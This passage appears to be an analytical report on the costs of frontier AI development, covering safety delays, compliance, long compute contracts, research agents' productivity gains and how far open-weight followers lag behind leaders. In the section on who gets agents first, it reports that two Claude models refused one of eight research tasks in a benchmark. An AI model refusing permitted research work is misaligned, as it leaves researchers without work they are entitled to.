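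Anthropic's caution has mainly caused delays. The company put off pretraining a new base model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft of the model's weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The weights are the model's parameters, and a thief who copied them could run the model without paying to train it. Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors.

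On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks to Anthropic's next model (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The extra time is for improving security and alignment (making the model behave as its developers intend). This delay is probably separate from the first, because Anthropic had already described that one in its prospectus. Pretraining will now start in January instead of November, and Amodei may postpone it again if he is not satisfied with progress by then (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

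*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier work to safety projects. At $1.4 million a year each, 100 people cost $16 million over six weeks. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). That wait could add up to two weeks to the development of each model generation.

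These costs depend on a developer's judgement as well as its technology. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that when OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic saw no need to.

A delay costs a small developer less. Six weeks of salaries for 200 staff at $500,000 a year each come to $11.5 million. If the developer has not yet rented its chips, waiting saves it roughly $4.5 million on a $100 million compute budget, because a dollar will buy about 5% more computation after the delay.

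### Testing and legal compliance

Most of the cost of testing a model before release is pay for the people who do it. Ten thousand test attempts of 500,000 tokens each cost $75,000 at $15 per million tokens, while 20 specialists working for three months at $500,000 a year cost $2.5 million. Testing can also delay a release. OpenAI said in August that it would expand its tests of Astra and slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

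Official estimates of what AI rules cost concern much smaller products than frontier models. In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission put compliance at €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, such as software that screens job applicants. Verification would add €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of 5% to 9% of the system's value. A study for the Commission estimated that a company without a quality-management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

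Lawmakers added the duties for general-purpose models later, so these figures do not cover them. The heaviest duties apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, who must test the models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. California's 2025 frontier AI law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. According to Anthropic's account of its training compute, most of its 2026 models are below the 10²⁶ threshold. California's legislative committees estimate what a bill will cost the state, but not what it will cost developers.

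An estimate therefore has to start from staff. Ten lawyers and compliance officers at $500,000 each cost $5 million a year. That is 2.5% of a $200 million budget but less than a hundredth of one percent of Anthropic's costs at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic surely employs more than ten, but the cost of reading and following a law does not grow in proportion to revenue, so compliance takes the largest share of the budget at the small developers that the law covers. Amodei has called for mandatory testing by government agencies or firms they license, and for outside evaluators inside each company. If governments adopt his proposals, developers will no longer choose how much testing to pay for.

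### Contracts that outlast the chips

Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays for a minimum amount even if it uses less. Anthropic has made such commitments to three cloud companies. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists them from the amended prospectus.

| Supplier | Minimum ($bn) | Period | Average per year ($bn) | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
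| Google | 121.3 | April 2026–July 2033 | 16.5 | Pays the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | 110.0 | May 2026–April 2036 | 11.0 | Only after an uncorrected material breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | 44.9 | November 2026–June 2033 | 6.7 | After a breach by Microsoft, or for capacity not delivered |

The three minimums come to about $34 billion a year, compared with the $18.8 billion that Anthropic spent on all its compute in the first nine months of 2026.

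Published totals for all of Anthropic's commitments range from $517 billion to more than $900 billion. The lowest is in The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, which was published before the prospectus. Anthropic has signed more commitments since then. Rijo reports that its commitment to Google rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the first filing and the amendment.

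The totals also differ in what they count. A contract might be for at least $5 billion of computing, rising to $8 billion if the supplier delivers everything it hopes to, with an option to buy another $4 billion. The total is $5 billion if it includes only the fixed amount, $8 billion with the contingent part and $12 billion with the option as well.

Anthropic's contracts contain all of these. The Culled Criterion's *Can AI Revenue Growth Pay for a $637 Billion Compute Tab?*, an article on a news site that uses AI to write its articles, divides its total into $431 billion of minimum spending or rent and $206 billion that is either stated as "up to" an amount or payable on delivery. Tully estimates a similar $630 billion for seven contracts and classes 70% of it ($441 billion) as non-cancellable.

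Another part of the range depends on whether the total includes leased chips. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts cloud purchases at $475 billion or more, and the total with chip leases at up to $750 billion. Mowshowitz puts commitments at roughly $800 billion. *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own total was $895.4 billion on 2 November and $900.9 billion eight days later. Sean also describes further Google capacity for 2028 to 2031, estimated at $125 billion to $150 billion, which Anthropic left out of its table of obligations. Adding it would bring the total above $1 trillion.

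Payment dates are more useful than any of these totals for estimating a yearly budget. Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. A total of $451.6 billion, including that first year's payments, is due by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest is due from 2031 to 2045. The first year's payments are 1.8 times what Anthropic would spend on compute in a year at its third-quarter rate. These payments also cover serving customers, so only part of them is a cost of building models.

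#### How a falling cost becomes fixed

A long contract can cancel the saving from better hardware. The table compares a five-year contract at $200 million a year with buying the same computation each year at a market price that falls by a factor of 1.49 a year, in line with hardware price-performance.

| Year | Five-year contract ($m) | Yearly purchases ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 200 | 134 |
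| 3 | 200 | 90 |
| 4 | 200 | 60 |
| 5 | 200 | 41 |
| Total | 1,000 | 525 |

By the fifth year, the developer with the contract pays about five times the market price. A buyer who expected the market to follow this path would sign only at about half the contract price, or $105 million a year. But rents rise in a shortage, and a long contract can then be cheaper, as it was for Anthropic in the third quarter.

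If a contract sets its minimum in dollars, as the three cloud deals do, lower prices may give the buyer more computation but do not reduce its bill. This matters little to a developer at the frontier, which would have spent the savings anyway, but a developer with a fixed target would pay for computing it did not need.

The payments also continue during a pause. Anthropic's commitments for the coming year average about $1.4 billion a week. If it delays a training run, it has to find another use for the chips or pay for them to stand idle, which makes caution more expensive for a company with long contracts.

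#### Who can sign

Amodei said in December 2025 that developers have to order capacity years before they know what revenue it will bring. A company that orders too little loses customers to competitors, and one that orders too much could be unable to pay. He said that Anthropic plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. Anthropic's customers have made far smaller commitments than it has. Kahn reports that many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, and that unfulfilled signed contracts totaled only about $10.8 billion in June.

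Suppliers accept this risk because Anthropic has money. By Sean's count, it had $146.7 billion of cash, short-term investments and undrawn credit at the end of September, about twice what it had to pay over the following year. It then raised $81 billion by listing its shares.

Even so, some of Anthropic's lenders rely on Broadcom's investment-grade credit rating instead of Anthropic's own. Forkast, a news site, describes separate companies, arranged by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, that borrow money to buy Google's AI chips, which they lease to Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips, supports the resale value behind about $30 billion of the safest debt.

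A newcomer without revenue or a guarantor pays more to borrow, if it can borrow at all. Repaying a $1 billion loan for chips over five years costs $237 million a year at 6% interest and $298 million at 15%, or 26% more for the same hardware. A supplier may also refuse to build a data centre for a customer that could fail before paying it off. The newcomer is then limited to leftover capacity at short-term prices, and in a shortage there may be too little at any price. A public laboratory with a government guarantee would not have this problem, because lenders would rely on the state.

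### Overhead for a small developer

Some of this overhead is hard to avoid, while some comes from a developer's size, its models' abilities or its caution. The table shows each item's cost for a developer with 200 staff at $500,000 each and $100 million a year of compute. The staffing levels, including five security engineers, are assumptions, and the coordination cost is calculated for 20 teams of ten.

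| Item | Hard for any developer to avoid ($m) | Added by scale, capability or caution ($m) | Do better chips lower it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 2.3 | Grows with headcount | No |
| Basic security | 2.5 | More if the developer keeps its weights secret | No |
| Pre-release testing | 2.5 | More for models with dangerous abilities | Slightly |
| Legal compliance | 5.0 | More above the legal thresholds | No |
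| Monitoring at OpenAI's rate | 0 | 6.0 | Yes |
| One six-week pause | 0 | 11.5 in salaries, up to 11.5 in idle compute | Only if no contract fixes the compute bill |

The first column adds up to $12.3 million, or about 6% of the $200 million that the developer spends on staff and compute. Most of it is already in the payroll, so an estimate that includes pay for all 200 people should not add it again. In a year with one six-week pause, monitoring and the pause cost up to $29 million, but a developer can avoid much of that by training a less capable model. OpenAI's monitoring rule for training and evaluation applies only to models at Sol's level or above. The Allen Institute publishes its weights, so it has no reason to delay a run to protect them from theft.

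A developer of this size also does not need a long contract while suppliers have unsold servers. At $2 an hour, $100 million rents about 5,700 chips for a year. At the March 2026 price for one-year contracts, it would have rented about 4,900 H100s.

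## Testing whether AI that does research lowers these costs

Researchers' pay and experiments are the two largest persistent costs so far, and AI agents (models that use tools to carry out long tasks on their own) could lower both. If agents write the code and choose experiments well, a developer needs fewer people and wastes fewer tests. Much of the payroll would then become a computing cost, which falls as chips improve. The savings depend on how far extra thinking can replace extra computation.

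### Four times the labour

One estimate comes from Tadepalli's equation, in which progress is proportional to *labour*^0.55 × *R&D compute*^0.45. If agents quadruple a company's research labour and it buys no more compute, progress would rise by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1.

Ryan Greenblatt, who devised the equation, strictly defines four times the labour in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Having the agents would have to be worth as much to the company as having no AI but technical staff who do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings, thinking and writing. Agents that only speed up coding do not meet this definition. If coding took half of a researcher's week and agents now do all of it, the researcher can do at most twice as much work.

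The equation is a special case of a more general formula that economists use for inputs that can partly replace each other:

*progress* ∝ (0.45 × *E*^*r* + 0.55 × *L*^*r*)^(1/*r*), with *r* = (*σ* − 1) ÷ *σ*

*E* is R&D compute and *L* is labour, each measured relative to its starting level. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one can replace the other. As *σ* approaches 1, the formula becomes Greenblatt's equation. When *σ* is 0, neither input can replace the other. The table shows how much faster progress becomes when labour grows and compute stays the same.

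| *σ* | 4x labour | 10x labour | 100x labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (easily replaced) | 2.5x | 5.1x | 41x |
| 1 (Greenblatt's equation) | 2.1x | 3.5x | 13x |
| 0.5 (hard to replace) | 1.7x | 2.0x | 2.2x |
| 0 (no replacement) | 1.0x | 1.0x | 1.0x |

Most of the plausible answers are fairly close together for a fourfold gain in labour, but they differ greatly for a hundredfold gain. At *σ* = 0.5, no number of agents can speed up progress by more than 2.2x. Some forecasters leave labour out. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), for example, assumes that experimental compute alone drives algorithmic progress, partly because that simplifies the forecast.

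### Do companies spend as the equation implies?

Greenblatt's equation implies that compute makes up 45% of a research budget, well below the 70% or so at MiniMax and Z.ai. Anthropic's share looks similar to that of those two companies. It spent at least $6.0 billion on compute for purposes other than serving customers in the first half of 2026. If R&D staff accounted for two thirds of its $3.15 billion staff bill, they cost $2.1 billion, and compute made up 74% of the combined cost. The exponent for labour would then be 0.26, so quadrupling labour would make progress only 1.4 times as fast.

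This comparison is flawed because agents run on chips but do the work of labour. Counting agents as labour would bring its share up to 55% only if Anthropic spent about $2.4 billion of its $6.0 billion on them. If half of its roughly 3,300 staff worked in R&D, that would be $1.4 million per R&D employee in six months.

OpenAI's figures suggest this is too much. Its median researcher used $600 of AI a day in August, at public rates, and the top tenth used more than $7,000, according to Mink in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*. So the average must have been at least $940 a day, or $118,000 over six months. It could be far higher if a few people use enormous amounts, but Anthropic would need an average twelve times this minimum. An exponent of 0.55 for labour is probably too high, unless companies wanted to hire many more researchers at current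 pay but could not find them.

### Why Whitfill and Wu got two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated *σ* from what companies did when prices changed. If wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can replace people with chips will buy many more chips per person. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 and fitted this equation:

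ln(*research compute* ÷ *staff*) = *σ* × ln(*wage* ÷ *price of compute*) + *constant*

The estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. When wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies used about 2.6% more compute per person, which means that compute and labor replace each other easily.

They then allowed for experiments growing along with the models by counting how many experiments near the size of a frontier model a company can run, rather than its raw compute. This number is the company's research compute divided by its training compute. The estimate became −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which implies that experiments and people cannot replace each other at all.

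The two versions give different results because one uses the price of a unit of computation and the other uses the price of a frontier-sized experiment. A unit of computation gets about a third cheaper each year, while a frontier-sized experiment gets about 3.4 times as expensive because frontier training runs grow faster than chips improve. In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. This means they were using compute in place of people if it was getting cheaper relative to wages, or paying more for experiments they could not do without if experiments were getting more expensive.

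The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu could not observe research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. Epoch AI's later estimates suggest that the ratio varies a good deal, with R&D compute other than final runs at about nine times the compute for final runs at OpenAI and three times at MiniMax. Whitfill and Wu's estimates also rely on headcounts that mix researchers with other staff, and on some wages taken from job postings and pay websites.

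Anthropic's accounts allow another estimate of *σ*. The 2.2x rise in the cost of an average employee, combined with cheaper chips, made labour about 3.3 times as expensive relative to compute, while computation per employee rose 2.1x. That implies a *σ* of about 0.6 (ln 2.1 ÷ ln 3.3), at which four times the labour speeds up progress by 1.8x. This estimate is based on one change at one company, and the compute includes serving customers. But it falls between the two published estimates and comes from a period when agents were already doing much of the work.

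### Evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI published an account of its own research. Mink reports that its agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of its research staff. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which handles well-defined tasks under human direction, some of them lasting several days. Its target for a fully automated researcher is March 2028.

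The 3.1 figure is the time agents spend running, measured in eight-hour days, so a night spent on a useless idea counts as much as a night spent solving a problem. People had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. In August, the number of experiments per person running them was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. The supply of compute had also grown, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from agents.

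According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this overstates the gain in productivity. In March, it asked 130 research staff how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model compared with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

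In one project, Anthropic had both human researchers and AI agents work on getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week, which cost about $54,000 at Anthropic's average cost of $1.4 million a year per employee. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

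METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot that randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. They had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. The task had an automatic score, which suits agents well. The gain over working without AI should be larger, since this comparison is with an earlier agent.

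### Can agents choose the experiments?

Running more experiments takes more chips, but AI agents can reduce the number needed by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill separately from coding. The AI model or human expert being tested designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, implemented and ran the experiments in every case. The eight open-ended tasks included selecting pretraining data and fine-tuning models. Each attempt could use 40 hours on one H100 and last up to 120 hours.

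The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and at least two attempted each task. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. For each task, Jaffe and Sherburn compared the chip time the best human attempt needed to reach a given score with the chip time a model needed.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of an expert's average cost per attempt. The chips cost only $80 (40 hours at $2), so most of the saving was presumably on pay. The balance would be different at a large developer. In the earlier example of a $90 million project, experiments cost about $67 million and the final run $22 million. If the 2.3x gain applied to the experiments, they would cost $29 million and the project about $52 million.

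The 2.3x gain might not fully apply to frontier development. Every TasteVal experiment fits on one chip and gives a result within hours, so the test cannot show whether a model can tell which ideas will still work at a thousand times the size. The 2.3x also measures speed on a single chip, where each experiment can build on the last. A developer that halves its number of chips runs fewer experiments in each round, so the same speedup may not let it use 2.3 times fewer chips.

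Jaffe and Sherburn also found that the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The final scores models reach, regardless of compute used, have kept doubling every 14.6 months. Agents are therefore getting much better at reaching a known level with fewer chips, while their best results improve at the old rate. This favours a developer with a fixed target over one trying to surpass every existing model.

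### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside investigation of a leading developer. Over 11 weeks between August and October, a small team studied internal data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR takes no payment for such work, but the companies it evaluates give it access to their models and free tokens (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

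METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic has been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the benchmark figure as about 1.9x the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Lorica adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4x if the data include other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

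Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic said the details could help rival companies move faster. An earlier disclosure suggests that the public figures were cautious. In August, Anthropic announced that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used the private version of the same report to calculate that one leading indicator implied 1.97x.

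#### How much labour would that take?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, calculated how productive the researchers must have become. Capability depends on training compute as well as methods, so by her reasoning methods must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If labour and experimental compute matter equally and the compute stays on its old path, labour must rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, she suggests perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

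Tadepalli objects that the compute for experiments would not have stayed on its previous trend. A company whose researchers become twice as productive has twice as many ideas to test, so it has a strong reason to double its R&D compute. If it does, progress doubles, but labour contributes only a factor of 2^0.55 (1.46x) and compute a factor of 2^0.45 (1.37x), so 55% of the gain is due to AI and 45% to the extra compute. Applying this split to METR's 80% reduces AI's share to 44%. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but not R&D compute.

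The difference affects what a year of faster progress costs. If agents did nearly all the work, Anthropic paid only to run them. If Tadepalli is right, it also had to buy proportionally more compute for experiments.

His calculation assumes that extra compute costs the same as the compute a company already has. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that he concedes this is probably false. AI's share reaches 80%, by his figures, only if the cost of extra compute rises about 2.5x with every doubling. Anthropic paid well above its long-term rates for short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026, but nothing it has published suggests a premium that steep.

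A rough estimate from the accounts puts Anthropic's R&D compute about 25% above its earlier trend. The company's compute spending rose about 4.1x a year from 2023 to 2025, and 4.8x between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. The share that did not go to serving customers also rose slightly, from about 63% in 2025 to at least 67% in the first half of 2026. Under Greenblatt's equation, 25% more compute speeds up progress by 1.11x, so the remaining 1.7x of a 1.9x acceleration has to come from something else.

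That is closer to METR's account than to Tadepalli's. But spending is a crude measure of computation, especially in a quarter when prices were high, and Anthropic could have moved chips from training runs to experiments without changing its total spending. Barlark quotes a researcher who was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", so extra compute probably matters more than it did before the agents were available.

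### Where the savings go

The effect on a developer's budget depends on what it does with the extra labour. Suppose a developer spends $110 million a year on 220 researchers at $500,000 each, and $90 million on compute for experiments. Suppose agents then make each researcher four times as productive and cost $235,000 a year per researcher, the lowest average consistent with OpenAI's figures. The table gives the budget in millions of dollars.

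| Case | Pay | Agents | Experiments | Total | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 110.0 | 0 | 90.0 | 200.0 | 1.0x |
| Same progress, Greenblatt's equation | 43.1 | 20.3 | 51.9 | 115.3 | 1.0x |
| Same progress, no replacement possible | 27.5 | 12.9 | 90.0 | 130.4 | 1.0x |
| Same budget, Greenblatt's equation | 74.8 | 35.2 | 90.0 | 200.0 | 1.7x |

Even if labour cannot replace compute at all, agents cut the budget by a third because the laboratory can do the same research with 55 people, though they add nothing to progress. The experiments cost as much as before and now make up 69% of the total, so the budget cannot fall below their cost.

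The saving depends most on the assumption that agents quadruple productivity. If they only double it, the cheapest budget under Greenblatt's equation is $169 million, and if they multiply it by less than 1.47, they cost more than they save. Some of the saving also depends on work that agents cannot take over, since a team of 55 may be too small to cover every specialism or answer alerts at night.

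The costs in the agents' column behave like hardware costs. Cheaper chips and more efficient models lower the price of a given amount of agent work, while wages tend to rise, so moving work from people to agents replaces part of a persistent cost with one that falls. But total spending on agents could still rise if usage grows faster than the price falls. At $7,000 a day, a researcher in OpenAI's top tenth uses $1.75 million of inference a year at public prices, more than the $1.5 million in shares that its average employee received in 2025. OpenAI pays less than public prices to use its own models, but a newcomer renting them pays the public price.

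Leading developers have so far used agents to go faster rather than to spend less. Anthropic's average headcount nearly tripled between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, while its researchers reported large gains in productivity. Agents also cannot yet sustain the acceleration by themselves. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that progress would keep accelerating without more people or compute if each one-point gain in capability on Epoch AI's index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the actual figure is 9% and rising. Until it reaches 15%, a leading developer that wants to keep accelerating has to keep paying for more people or compute.

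They also list what outsiders most need to know, including how R&D spending is split between people, data, experiments and running agents. No leading developer publishes this split. Without it, a cost table can easily count agents twice, once in R&D compute and again as a saving in wages.

#### Who gets the agents first

The company that trains a model can use it for research before anyone else. Mink points out that its staff also get time to learn how to assign work to the model and when to step in, and that they keep this experience after the model's public release. If the best agents' efficiency at choosing experiments doubles every three months, as in TasteVal, a rival that gets each model three months late needs twice the experimental compute to learn as much. By Greenblatt's equation, a rival with the same compute as the leader progresses at 73% of the leader's speed.

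Laboratories that get access late may also get incomplete access. Opus 5.5 and another Claude model, Fable 5.1, refused to do one of the eight TasteVal tasks, so a laboratory that depends on rented agents may still need people for some of the research. Mink notes that OpenAI's production safety checks can also slow or stop legitimate work on Astra.

The delay matters much less to a developer with a fixed target. Such a developer can wait until a model is publicly released, then rent an agent that chooses small experiments better than the best of several human experts, at a thirtieth of the cost. The developer still has to pay for the chips that run those experiments, and for a few people who can judge whether a result from one chip will hold on thousands.

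## Testing whether followers can avoid these costs

Agents make the search for better methods cheaper, and a company a few months behind the leaders may be able to skip part of that search because others have already done it. In the earlier example of a $90 million project, the final run cost $22 million and testing ideas at three sizes cost the other $67 million. A follower that knew the results of every test would pay only for the final run. If it knew only which ideas had survived the two smaller rounds, it would still have to run the ten largest tests, and would pay $45 million in total.

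No company publishes how much of a leader's search it repeated. But comparing a follower's lag with the lag expected from its smaller compute budget gives a rough measure of how much of that search it avoided.

### The lag to expect from a smaller budget

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat a model's performance as the result of two conversions. Hardware turns dollars into operations, and algorithms turn operations into performance:

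*performance* = *algorithms*(*hardware*(*investment*))

When chips or methods improve, a given level of performance becomes cheaper to reach (the access effect), and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect). Both terms come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to training data. The access effect can be very large. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But leading developers benefit from the performance effect as much as anyone, so they can stay ahead while their old capabilities spread.

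At the rates of improvement used earlier, the cost of matching a $22 million run falls to $2.5 million in a year. If a developer spends $22 million again, it gains about 0.36 points on Ho and colleagues' capability scale. A rival that spends $220 million each time gains the same amount, so it stays 0.39 points ahead (0.168 × ln 10). The leading models have improved by about 0.55 points a year, so that lead is a little over eight months of progress.

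A follower with a tenth of the compute and the same methods should therefore be about eight months behind. A tenfold difference probably understates the compute gap for some real followers. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

The gap in compute may also be growing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If followers' computing power grows only as fast as the world's stock, a tenfold gap becomes 13-fold after a year, which adds about a month to the lag. Chinese followers may grow even more slowly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States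 since 2022, and about 10% to China.

Pilz and colleagues describe one case in which followers do catch up. Performance on some tasks has a ceiling. For example, software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. Leaders have almost nothing left to gain on such tasks, so every improvement in efficiency brings others closer to them. A developer that only aims to do a task of this kind can wait for the cost to fall.

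### How far behind followers are

Many of the closest followers are Chinese companies that publish their models' weights, so the lag of open-weight models is a usable measure of how far followers trail. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model matched each open model's score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

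These lags depend on the day they are measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. When they were released, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130.

The average lag across many models is a little longer. Epoch AI puts it at four months since January 2026, measured on its own capability index. The dated list in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives about three months for October 2025.

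Followers are further behind in cybersecurity. The lag of six to seven months given earlier for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 comes from Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind, a smaller gap than the six to ten months through most of 2025.

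All these tests may make followers look more capable than they are. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compares results on nine public benchmarks with results on eight private ones, whose questions are secret. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. A developer can raise its model's score on a public benchmark by training on the questions, or on similar material, without making the model better at anything else.

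The capability scale can turn each lag into the compute gap that would explain it, if leader and follower used equally good methods:

*compute gap* = e^(0.55 × *lag in years* ÷ 0.168)

| Comparison | Lag | Compute gap that would explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Raschka) | 93 days | 2.3x |
| Amazon Ergo (Raschka) | 177 days | 4.9x |
| Best open models since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months | 3x |
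| Public benchmarks (LessWrong post) | 4–6 months | 3–5x |
| Private benchmarks (LessWrong post) | 8–10 months | 9–15x |

On Epoch's index, open models perform about as well as expected with a third of the leaders' compute. If they actually have a tenth, they are getting roughly three times as much out of each unit of compute as the leaders. On the private benchmarks, they perform about as well as expected with a tenth of the compute, so by that measure they would have no such advantage.

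I would not lean hard on any one row.

The 0.168 comes from only three generations of Llama models, and nobody outside Moonshot or Amazon knows how much compute went into Kimi or Ergo. The leaders may also be moving faster than 0.55 points a year. If they have doubled their pace, as METR estimates for Anthropic on well-specified tasks, every figure in the last column must be squared, and Epoch's four months would correspond to a ninefold gap.

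The measured lag also depends on the index. The programmer Simon Willison notes that a different Artificial Analysis index scored Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Raschka points out that the leaders may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If a leader uses a model internally for three months before selling it, a three-month lag between public releases is really a six-month lag.

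### How followers learn what works

Epoch AI asks whether anything that might make up for a shortage of compute helps the follower much more than the leader. If both can use a new method, a tenfold gap stays tenfold.

Published papers generally save followers little money relative to the leaders, because the leaders can use them too. OpenAI and Google can copy the memory-saving model design and the reinforcement-learning method that DeepSeek has published, for example. The leaders also publish less than they used to. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Papers still reduce a follower's own costs, because it can skip ideas that others have shown to be useless or adopt settings that already work.

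Open weights are more useful to a follower because it can download a model, skip pretraining and pay only for post-training. But Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) distinguishes open weights from open source, which also includes the training data and code needed to replicate a model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full data recipe. A follower that downloads such a model gets the result of the original developer's research without learning which ideas failed. That is enough if it only wants to match a released model, but to train the next one it still has to work out the data for itself.

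Staff who change employers bring some of that missing knowledge with them. Pilz and colleagues thought these moves had become the main way efficiency improvements spread. Epoch AI notes that staff also move to the leading developers, which pay more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

Knowing only that something can be done can help a follower a lot. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several companies produced their own within months. Epoch estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. A follower knows which approach to pursue and that it can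 succeed, so it can put all its chips on one idea instead of spreading them over ten.

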